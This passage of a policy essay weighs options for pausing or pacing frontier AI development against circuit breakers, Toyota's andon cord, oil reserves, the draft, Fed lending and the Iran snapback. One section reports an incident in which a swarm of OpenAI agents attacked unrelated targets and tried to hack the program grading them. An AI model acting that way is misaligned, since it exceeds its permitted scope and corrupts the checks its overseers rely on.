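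*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked for the effect during a market collapse, in a small group of shares subject to both individual price ceilings and a market-wide breaker. On one measure, the pull of the ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within three percentage points of the breaker. A result from so few shares could easily be atypical.

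US evidence from March 2020 points the other way. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) used detailed records of trades and price quotes and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March before reversing. On the four days with halts, the index fell further after trading reopened, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached 13%.

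The Working Group's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a fall that continues after a halt does not show whether people rushed to sell before it. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after a single second, so most of the selling pressure had built up overnight. The index approached the threshold gradually during the day only on 18 March. The WFE study is better evidence because it examines what traders did before halts, though exchanges have an interest in the answer.

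These findings may be compatible if the strength of the effect depends on the design. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, and the second one shut the market for the day, so anyone who had not sold by then could not sell until the next trading day. The US thresholds of October 1997 were also close together, and regulators thought that this, along with the prospect of an early close, might have added to the selling after the first halt. Today's US thresholds are six percentage points apart, and the first two stops are short. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in theory, a halt tied to volatility would produce less of a magnet effect than one tied to a price.

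### Toyota's cord

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord or, in some plants now, press a button. This lights up a signal board called an andon, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving at first. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the leader cancels the alarm. If not, that section of the line stops at a fixed point, by which time workers at neighbouring stations have finished their tasks. Small stocks of cars between sections let the rest of the factory keep running for a while.

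Most pulls therefore don't stop the line. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky found that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. A mistaken pull usually takes up little more than a minute of a team leader's time, so Toyota can encourage workers to pull the cord when they are unsure.

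Workers must also believe that nobody will punish them for pulling the cord. At the General Motors plant in Fremont, California, managers had treated stopping the line as almost unforgivable. Toyota and General Motors reopened the plant as a joint venture in 1984 with many of the same workers, gave them the cord, and soon produced cars of far better quality. The cord does not explain all of the improvement, because Toyota also changed the rest of the production system.

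### What carries over to AI

The disruption a needless stop would cause should influence who can order one. Toyota can let every worker stop the line because a mistaken pull causes so little disruption. An AI company could do much the same for a single training run or group of AI agents, if it could save the work and resume within hours. OpenAI has built a central system for halting its own jobs, which suggests that engineers can make this kind of stop practical. Stopping frontier development across several countries by mistake could delay work by months, so such an order would call for something closer to the reactor's vote. But the vote would add little protection if all the evaluators used the same tests or depended on one developer's data.

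During a pause, people would still have to guard stored models against theft, monitor the models in use and continue safety research, just as operators must keep cooling a reactor after shutting it down. An order that cut power to every data centre might interrupt that work, as well as hospitals and businesses that depend on AI. ISO's controlled stop would be better when there is time for one. ISO's separation of reset from restart would also be useful, because the end of an emergency would then not automatically authorise the next training run.

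The magnet effect is a more worrying precedent, because a developer who expected a pause at a certain level of capability might hurry to finish a large training run first. The incentive could be much stronger than in US share trading, where a halt usually lasts 15 minutes, and closer to that in China, where the second halt lasted until the next day. But a training run takes far longer to organise than a share sale, and nobody has evidence yet of how developers would behave.

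All four devices depend on an authority that can make the stop happen. A factory owner controls the factory, and US exchanges share a regulator and a common set of rules. Even so, futures trading continued for a minute after each halt in March 2020 because one exchange relied on a telephone call. Rival AI companies in countries that distrust one another have no equivalent of that call, and each would have a reason to be the last to stop. Nobody can recall open-weight models, so they come close to the machines ISO exempts because an emergency stop would not make them safer.

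Engineers in these industries also know what to measure, and they have learned from mistakes. A reactor's water level has a known safe range, while experts still disagree about which AI capabilities should count as dangerous. The US arrived at its present thresholds for halting trading after one halt came too early and one crash triggered no halt, and the market survived both. Machine stops and the Toyota cord are used constantly, so people can easily find out whether they work, whereas governments may hold oil stocks and emergency powers for decades without using them. An AI pause might have to work the first time anyone needed it, after only rehearsals.

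## Reserves and dormant powers

Governments have emergency tools that they seldom use, including oil stocks, the register for a US military draft, the power of central banks to lend in a crisis and, until 2025, a clause that could bring back UN sanctions on Iran. Such tools can decay from disuse, and people may find other uses for them.

### Oil stocks

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, a year after Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and some of its allies. The founding treaty requires each member to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net oil imports, so net exporters are exempt. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, oil that companies hold for ordinary business counts towards the 90 days. Holding oil only for emergencies costs more. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, in salt caverns near the Gulf Coast,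 costs about $200 million a year to run, and holding 400 million barrels at $70 each would tie up another $28 billion.

The IEA owns no oil. When supplies fail, its staff estimate the loss and compare it with commercial stocks and producers' spare capacity. According to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf Arab states, a collective release then needs the unanimous agreement of the IEA's Governing Board. The IEA expects this to take a couple of days. Any government can also release its own stocks without the others. The members have acted together six times in 52 years.

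| Date | Disruption | Oil offered |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings in demand |
| September 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Libyan civil war | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | About 63 million barrels |
| April 2022 | The same | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | War in the Middle East | 400 million barrels |

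The 2026 release came after oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). Members in Asia and Oceania could offer their oil immediately, but the IEA (2026) expected stocks in the Americas and Europe to become available only from the end of March, more than two weeks after the decision.

The IEA says its system is not a tool for intervening in prices, while Bloomberg described governments as trying to contain a price spike. Responding to an oil shortage is hard to separate from intervening in prices in practice, because most people experience a shortage as a high price.

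The United States has also used its reserve for purposes unrelated to shortages. Clayton (2012) noted that it had several times released oil on its own, for reasons that included raising revenue. In 1996 and 1997 it sold about 28 million barrels, mostly to raise money for the federal budget. From 2015 Congress ordered much larger sales, spread over the following decade, and used the expected proceeds to help pay for budget deals, roads, medical research and tax cuts. In 2022 President Biden ordered the sale of 180 million barrels to bring down fuel prices after Russia's invasion, and part of that counted towards the IEA's releases. By mid-2023 the reserve held less than half its 2010 peak, and less than at any time in 40 years. Congress had by then cancelled 140 million barrels of its planned sales.

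The reserve remained usable after these sales. In 2026 the United States still made the largest contribution of any country, 172.2 million barrels, according to figures published by the combustion research foundation IFRF. But each sale for revenue left less for the next emergency, and the legislators who spent the money were unlikely to be in office when it came.

### Draft registration

The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, when the president's legal authority to do so expired. It still registers young men in case Congress restores that authority. Starting a draft would take both Congress and the president. The Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026) reports a budget of $31.3 million for 2025 and 14.9 million men on the register. In 2022 the agency had 124 authorised full-time posts and more than 9,000 volunteers, who would staff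 local boards if a draft began.

The Selective Service System has decayed once already. After President Ford suspended registration in 1975, the agency, which had once had nearly 1,000 area offices, shrank to ten headquarters and about 98 full-time staff, a condition that the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2021) calls "deep standby". At the end of the decade, the Pentagon wanted its first draftees 30 days after mobilisation began. The agency thought it would need 110 days, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated 65 to 95 (Goldich, *Standby Draft Registration*, 1982).

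After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Congress provided $13.3 million in June 1980 to revive draft registration, which resumed that July. By 1982 the agency's estimate had fallen to 13 days. Goldich thought this figure might be somewhat optimistic but still judged the improvement significant. The main obstacle was now the armed forces' limited capacity to train draftees, which a better register could not increase.

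The register has since deteriorated again. In 2019 it covered 92% of the men required to register, but by the end of 2025 only 78.7%, probably partly because Congress stopped requiring students to register to receive federal aid. The Congressional Research Service had warned that this could affect nearly half a million registrations a year. The Justice Department has not prosecuted anyone since January 1986 for failing to register. Even a complete list goes out of date as people move. In 1982 government auditors estimated that 20 to 40% of the addresses for the men first in line for a draft could be wrong.

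The Pentagon's side of the plan was old too. Auditors reported in 2018 that it still used a 1994 timetable, under which the first draftees would report on day 193. Officials considered the timetable realistic, had done no new analysis, and had no operational plans that would require a draft. In 2020 a national commission recommended regular exercises, and in 2025 the agency rehearsed, among other things, how it would deliver selected men to the military.

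In December 2025 Congress ordered the agency to register men automatically, using other federal records. The agency expects the system to cost about $6 million to build, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026). It sent draft rules to the White House in March 2026 but withdrew them on 23 July, according to Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* (2026). Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration, thinks the White House feared that visible steps towards a draft during a war with Iran would hurt it politically. Neither the White House nor the agency gave a reason. The legal deadline is 19 December 2026, and *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a flyer from another campaign group, COMD, states that the agency had published no details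 by 27 November.

If Hasbrouck is right, even maintaining a dormant power can be politically difficult, because the public may see it as a sign that the government is about to use it. Opponents of draft registration argued in the 1980s that it was the first step towards conscription. That suspicion remains, although no draft has followed in 46 years.

### Emergency lending by central banks

Banks let depositors withdraw money on demand but lend much of it out for years, so even a sound bank can fail if too many depositors want their money at once. A central bank can prevent this by lending the bank cash against its assets. The US Federal Reserve does so for ordinary banks through its discount window. Since 1932 it has also had the power to lend more widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances". It made 123 such loans in the 1930s, worth about $1.5 million in all, and then none for more than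 70 years. In March 2008 it used the power to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, and that September it agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion.

The Fed's emergency lending power costs almost nothing to keep, since the Fed creates the money it lends, and the borrowers of 2008 repaid their loans with interest. The more serious drawback is moral hazard among banks that expect a rescue.

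Most of the evidence on this concerns rescues and state guarantees in general, and much of it comes from Germany. Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter (2012) studied German banks from 1995 to 2006, using the fact that regional politics influenced which banks the authorities rescued but not how risky those banks were. A large increase in a bank's expectation of rescue raised its probability of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. Reint Gropp and colleagues (2014) studied how German savings banks responded when they lost their state guarantees after a legal dispute. The savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers, while other German banks did not.

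In an earlier comparison of banks across rich countries, Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel (2011) found instead that protected banks did not take more risk, unless the state owned them, but their competitors took much more. One possible explanation is that protected banks could borrow cheaply and reduce their competitors' profits.

Itamar Drechsler and colleagues (2016) examined central bank loans directly, using European Central Bank records from the euro crisis. Weak banks borrowed more than strong ones, offered riskier collateral and used the loans to buy risky assets such as the bonds of struggling governments. The study covers what banks did once they could borrow, so it doesn't establish whether expecting help had led them to take more risk beforehand. The German studies are better evidence on expectations, and they suggest the effect is real, at least for banks.

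Congress restricted the Fed's power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed may no longer use it to rescue a single failing company. It must lend through programmes open to a broad class of borrowers, which the Fed's rule defines as at least five borrowers. It may not lend to insolvent firms, and it must take enough collateral to protect taxpayers. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance, and the Fed must report to Congress within seven days.

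Despite these limits, the Fed opened a series of programmes within weeks of the pandemic's start in 2020. The Treasury's new role mattered more that November, when its secretary, Steven Mnuchin, declined to extend several of the programmes beyond December, although the Fed wanted to keep them.

The Fed used the power again in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day. The Fed later found in a review that the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the discount window in 2022 and did not have the right collateral in place. After the bank failed, the Fed offered other banks loans of up to a year and accepted their bonds as collateral at face value, even where the market price was lower. By late 2023 the interest rate on those loans had fallen below the rate the Fed paid on banks' deposits, so banks could borrow from the Fed, deposit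 the money there and keep the difference. The Fed raised the loan rate in January 2024 and ended new lending that March, as scheduled.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western powers wanted to be able to restore the UN's sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution to do so. Security Council Resolution 2231 avoided this problem by making the sanctions return by default. If any state in the deal reported a serious breach, six earlier resolutions would come back into force unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted. A Western permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. This arrangement, called the snapback, needed no budget, but it was due to expire on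 18 October 2025.

The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that the United States had given up its right to use it by leaving, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, started the process on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. It had also restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides reached no agreement. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay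 also received four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China called the snapback legally void. The UN committee and expert panel that monitored the old sanctions had closed in 2016, and Russia and China opposed reviving either body. The snapback restored the sanctions in law, as designed, but it could not make Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, enforce them.

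### How the designs differ

| | Oil stocks | US draft | Fed emergency lending | Snapback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic or discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary | Automatic 30 days after a complaint, unless the Council voted otherwise |
| Who decides | All IEA members, or one government for its own stocks | Congress and the president | The Fed's board and the Treasury secretary | Any one state in the deal |
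| Expiry date | None | Authority to draft expired in 1973; registration has no end date | None for the power, but each programme is temporary | October 2025 |
| Practice runs | Regular exercises since 2002 | Exercises, some with the military | Banks can test the discount window | None |

Of the four, only the snapback made action the default. This was possible because it restored measures the Council had already adopted, so nobody had to negotiate their content in a crisis. An AI agreement could work similarly if its members had to vote to let development continue after a warning, rather than to stop it. That would prevent one reluctant member from blocking a pause, but it would also let one member cause a needless pause. The snapback lacked the common regulator that US stock exchanges have.

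The effect of an expiry date depended on whether it applied to a single use of a power or to the power itself. The Fed's programmes were temporary, but the Fed kept the power to create more. The snapback power itself had an expiry date, so Britain, France and Germany had to start the process by mid-September 2025 or lose it, though they might have preferred to keep it as a threat while talks continued. Limiting the length of each AI pause would reassure people who fear a permanent one, but an expiry date on the ability to pause could encourage governments to use it before it lapsed, even if the danger had not grown.

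The IEA has taken practice more seriously than most. It tests by email whether members can communicate and supply data in an emergency, and it trains officials in Paris on invented disruptions. Members also review one another's stockholding arrangements every five years. The exercises can uncover practical failures like Silicon Valley Bank's before a real emergency, but they would not reveal whether a government under pressure would give up its oil.

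### Where the comparison with AI fails

A pause would withhold something people want, whereas an oil reserve supplies it. Drivers benefit within weeks of an oil release, and taxpayers have already paid most of the cost. A pause would immediately harm developers, their investors and their customers. If it worked, it would prevent a disaster, but nobody could prove that the disaster would otherwise have happened. The US reserve suggests that governments use a popular tool too readily, but a government with the power to pause AI might be more likely to hesitate too long. The banking evidence also applies poorly to AI, because banks expect to gain money from a rescue, while AI developers would expect to lose money from a pause.

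Supplying oil is also easier to do alone than pausing AI. Extra American oil lowers prices around the world whether or not France contributes, but a pause by the United States alone would not slow AI developers elsewhere. The IEA has a mild version of this problem because non-members could buy up the oil its members release, so it asks major consumers such as China and India not to stockpile during a release.

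The snapback and the draft are closer to a pause in this respect. Snapback sanctions fail to the extent that other countries keep trading. A draft compels people who may not want to comply, and it depends on knowing who they are and where to find them. A pause would need a comparable register of data centres and chips, which could go out of date at least as fast as the addresses in a draft register.

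An oil reserve is also much easier to measure than the ability to pause AI. The IEA publishes its members' stocks every month as a number of days of imports, so anyone can see when a country falls short. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for pausing AI. The draft planners' estimates may be a better model than the IEA's figure, since they estimated how long it would take to carry out an order. For AI, the equivalent would be the number of days between an order to pause and the day the last training run it covers stops.

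## Does having the capability make its use more likely?

Supporters of a pause option say that governments can build it without leaning towards a pause. Sceptics have good reason to test that claim. The invented example assumed that building the ability would not raise the chance of using it needlessly. If that chance passed about 19%, someone in the example who put the danger at 2% would no longer want the option.

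### When the means are already paid for

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh explained how one policy can lead to another that many supporters of the first would have opposed. In what he called a cost-lowering slippery slope, the first policy makes the second cheaper. A city that puts up cameras to deter street crime has already bought much of what it needs to track people's movements. Some voters who would have rejected a tracking system as too expensive may accept it as a cheap upgrade. Gun registration makes confiscation easier in the same way. Anyone who likes the first policy but fears the second may therefore be right to oppose both.

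A register of AI chips, a corps of inspectors and a law specifying who can order a halt would also make a pause cheaper. Suppose, in the invented example, that building the ability costs 50 rather than 2, as a worldwide inspection system might. Someone who sees a 7% chance that a pause is necessary would expect an immediate pause to avert a loss of 70. They would oppose it if the total cost were 100, with 50 for building the ability and 50 for the pause itself. Once the ability exists, a pause costs only the remaining 50, and they would consider it worthwhile.

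But that person would do even better to wait for a warning, which is worth about 38 to them, compared with 20 for pausing at once. The smaller loss from pausing is a reason for them to pause in an emergency rather than straight away. If the loss from building the ability is only 2, as in the original example, the effect almost disappears. The probability at which an immediate pause beats doing nothing falls from 5.2% to 5%.

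The effect on politics could be larger, because without the means to carry it out, an international pause is closer to impossible than to merely difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A working verification system would weaken the objection that a pause is infeasible, though not the objection that it is undesirable. Some people who now reject a pause as impractical would presumably come to support one.

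A pause option therefore probably makes a pause more likely, and its supporters cannot honestly promise that it won't. They want a pause to become more likely when the danger is real, but sceptics object that it would also become more likely when the danger is not real.

Refusing to build the ability also limits later choices, because building takes time. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that without groundwork people will either fail to coordinate or have to do it "via much worse mechanisms". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, accepts that nobody may ever need the ability. He wants to start on it now because many experts think an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) is plausible within two years. If an inspection system takes three years to build and the warning comes one year before the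 danger, a government that waits for the warning to start building won't have the system ready in time for an inspected pause.

Unprepared governments might also intervene badly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) predicts that the speed of progress will eventually alarm politicians enough to make them act. If nobody can offer them a clever way to slow AI down, he expects them to "just shut down a lab or two", ban the deployment of new models or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now illegal. Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder, but he suggests that pacing could suit people who want AI to advance quickly, because it might spare the industry something close to nationalisation.

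This argument depends on correctly forecasting whether governments would intervene without a prepared tool. If they would intervene anyway, the tool replaces a cruder one and adds few extra interventions, but if they would otherwise do nothing, some of the interventions it makes possible will be new. American politics at the end of 2026 could support either forecast. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled and that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but also that Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, will control both houses of Congress from January.

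A more practical protection is to have one body maintain the tools and another decide, under a stricter rule, whether to use them. The US military draft already works this way. An agency keeps the register, and Congress and the president decide together whether to draft anyone. Amodei similarly proposes letting the government block the training or release of AI models that pose an unacceptable risk, but only through "a well-defined administrative process".

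Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports that power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Separating the roles should still help prevent hasty or accidental use. It protects much less against a gradual change in political mood, because a legislature can relax its own rule.

### Taking more risk because there is a brake

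Moral hazard is probably weaker among AI developers than it was among German banks, because a pause would cost the developers money.

The threat of a pause is a weaker deterrent to recklessness if one company's behavior halts every company, because the reckless company bears only part of the loss. A company that had fallen behind might even welcome the interruption. Halting only the company that caused the alarm would remove the temptation to trigger a pause, but would give that company a strong reason to hide what had happened. That rule would need outsiders stationed at the company who could report incidents themselves.

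Companies can also use safety work to justify moving faster. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. He admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and is inducing others to do both. A company that had helped build the ability to pause could reason similarly, and feel entitled to go faster because that ability existed.

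ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is probably not moral hazard, because the company had no pause mechanism to rely on, and Amodei attributes the industry's recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The figure is better evidence that a company can sincerely support a slowdown while speeding up.

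Governments may be more prone to moral hazard than developers. A minister who has the power to pause AI development has an excuse to put off duller work on security, testing and liability. The best reply is to require that work whether or not the power exists, just as ISO forbids manufacturers from treating a machine's emergency stop as a substitute for guards. Amodei's proposed law would do this in part. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The objection is therefore a reason to pass a pause power together with ordinary safety rules, and it would be much more serious if legislators passed the pause power alone.

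### Rushing to beat the trigger

Developers may rush to finish a model before a pause, as traders may rush to trade before a halt (the "magnet effect"), and the longer the pause, the greater the temptation. A company that completes a training run the week before a six-month pause holds the strongest model for six months, because its rivals cannot train a better one. It might cut its safety tests short to finish in time, and the threat of a pause would then have made developing the model more dangerous.

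Developers would have less to gain by rushing to beat short, repeated delays than one long stop. Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait would follow every such model, so there would be no single date to beat. A developer that finished early would benefit only because its wait would also end early.

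Developers would know in advance when the rule would take effect, perhaps for months while legislators debated it, and could bring work forward to finish before then. Legislators could reduce the advantage of doing so by applying the rule to recently finished models, although the companies that made them would certainly object.

Even without a pause option, developers who feared a sudden crackdown of the kind Leicht describes would have reason to rush. But a published threshold gives them a specific point to rush towards, and also lets them plan to stop just short of it. Rushing is therefore harder to prevent through design than moral hazard, and a badly chosen trigger could do real harm even if nobody ever ordered a pause.

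### Advocates who also want a pause

Some of the people designing these tools also want a pause. Barnett and Scher hope that the Off Switch will eventually lead to a Halt. The AI Futures Project wants to pause much sooner. A week after the July statement, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made tentative proposals for slowing American development. On 1 December Lifland wrote for the same group that the best course was to pause AI research and development "as soon as possible" and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The group would have development resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

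Leicht thinks a pause would be a mistake but wants many of the same mechanisms ready, so support for the tools does not show how a person hopes to use them. An opponent could still reasonably suspect that the tools are the first step in a campaign for a pause. That suspicion is more justified when it comes to details, because people who expect to need a pause soon will tend to favour sensitive triggers and demanding restart conditions. Sceptics who stay out of the design leave those choices to them.

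Conditional promises can also turn into demands. In his August letter, Senator Bernie Sanders used the July statement to demand an immediate pause. As Zvi Mowshowitz records, he also quoted three AI companies' earlier promises to hold back under certain conditions, and wrote, "That moment is here." In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures fell behind. In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reached a "critical" level of capability before strong safeguards were in place, and Meta made a similar promise.

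This is the clearest case so far, though an imperfect one, of someone moving from having the option of a pause to arguing for one. Sanders argued that the conditions had been met, which is the argument to expect when a promise is conditional. A few days earlier, OpenAI had invoked its critical threshold for one model and locked that model down, though Mowshowitz thought the company had no interest in an extended pause. The parties disagreed mainly about what the threshold required, and clearer wording would have left them less to argue about.

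### A brake that nobody will pull

Nate Soares has nearly the opposite worry. In his clause-by-clause criticism of the July statement, he accused the signatories of "softpedaling". They wrote that a better future was "not guaranteed", when by his account the experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also objected to the mention of "security measures", which he considers futile against rapidly self-improving machines. He thought readers would believe that ordinary techniques could solve the problem.

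If he is right, a pause option could weaken the will to pause. A government might set up a modest monitoring office, announce that it had dealt with the danger, and do nothing more. In Barnett and Scher's proposal, using the Off Switch depends on sufficient political will, which the equipment cannot supply.

There is even less will to slow down internationally. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September call for a slowdown by accusing American organisations of "fearmongering", and that China has no plans to slow its development.

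But opinion can change in days, and inspection systems take longer to build. Before the Hugging Face breach, Mowshowitz thought forcing companies to slow down would be premature. In August he still did not think each company should stop on its own, but he was "a lot less confident about this than I was two weeks ago". The signatories of the 2023 letter also found that wanting a pause is of little use without the means to carry it out.

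Soares is right that the tools could become an excuse for inaction, and he has good reason to ask for blunter language, even if it would have meant fewer signatures. But neither point is a reason not to build the tools.

The sceptic's fear and Soares's may both be justified, but for different kinds of pause. A government acting alone could find it too easy to order a domestic pause, while rival powers might fail to use an agreement to pause even in a real emergency.

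### Amodei's seven weeks

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He later signed the July statement, which did not call for a slowdown. Less than seven weeks after that, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that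 within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also thought extra time had become more useful. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, and that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought another year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

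His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
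3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Most of this plan is about building an option to pause. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government backs them with serious penalties. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

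Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism cannot explain much of Amodei's change of mind, because the tools the July signatories wanted still did not exist in September. Amodei's own explanation, that the evidence had changed, is only partly convincing. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach about a week before the July statement came out, so he presumably knew of it when he signed. But important details emerged in August, when it became known that OpenAI had trained models for months while they could communicate through what amounted to a shared message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation late that month. Amodei's other reason, the acceleration, was a trend still under way.

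The July statement may also have made it easier to ask for a slowdown. It showed that more than a thousand people at competing companies were willing to discuss the idea publicly, and Amodei took the name of his essay from it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported his proposal within days. We cannot tell from one case whether Amodei would have written the same essay without the statement or hesitated to go first.

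Even so, Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he still opposed a pause on 30 November. By then, Anthropic had taken only limited steps. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training. According to Constantin, no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

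Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he suspects that estimate is slightly too low. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which he predicts would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming acceleration. He also values the wait as practice.

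In Amodei's case, then, having the option to slow down and using it were separate decisions, but he made both within a short time. That fits the view that he was responding to evidence. It also fits a mild version of the slippery slope, in which talking about being able to slow down makes some slowing more acceptable. Reassuring evidence would help tell these explanations apart, since someone following the evidence would speed up again rather than find reasons to keep going slowly. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

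## What can be slowed: compute, training and AI-run research

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes limits on training, on post-training (later tuning that can give a trained model new skills) and on inference (running the model). A limit on one may do little about the others. If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on training comes too late, and governments would have to restrict who can run or tune it. They would also have to restrict inference to stop AI agents from doing AI research without supervision.

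### How ready the tools are

Barnett and colleagues grade 35 measures by technological readiness. A high grade means no technological hurdle remains, a medium grade means real-world use would take significant effort, and a low grade means there is no working prototype or important aspects are still undefined.

| Grade | Chips and data centres | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres | Outside tests of models; channels for whistleblowers | Restricting open-weight releases |
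| Medium | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres; chips that can only do inference | Auditors who work inside the company | Protecting stored models from theft |
| Low | Chips that report their location or enforce limits; controls on home computers | AI systems that act as auditors | Models that run only on particular hardware; models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |

The grades don't measure political feasibility. Shutting down chip factories gets a high grade because other countries could confirm it from satellite images and electricity use, but it would meet enormous resistance. Most of the plans for a halt in the paper also depend on at least some low-graded measures.

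The clearest change since July 2025 is that Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators. Lifland and colleagues mention that METR has already had access there similar to an employee's, which shows that auditing from inside a company is workable, at least where the company wants it. But the evaluators are there by invitation, and a developer that regretted the arrangement could presumably end it.

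Hardware-based checks have progressed less. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues still listed them among the technologies that needed to be developed quickly. They think auditors and government enforcement would be enough to supervise American companies, but that an agreement between countries would need checks that are harder to tamper with.

### Controls in the hardware

According to a UN (2025) advisory brief on verifying frontier AI, outsiders can check the amount and allocation of compute now or will be able to soon. This is easier because only a few companies own enough chips to matter. But counting chips does not show what they are being used for, and engineers hope to fill that gap with controls built into the chips.

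*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Aguirre, describes several technical ways to enforce limits on compute. A model could need repeated licence signals, each covering only a small amount of work, so a regulator could turn the model off by withholding the next signal. A governor could limit how fast a model runs. Chips could also produce a cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used in a training run, which would let a developer show that it had stayed within a limit.

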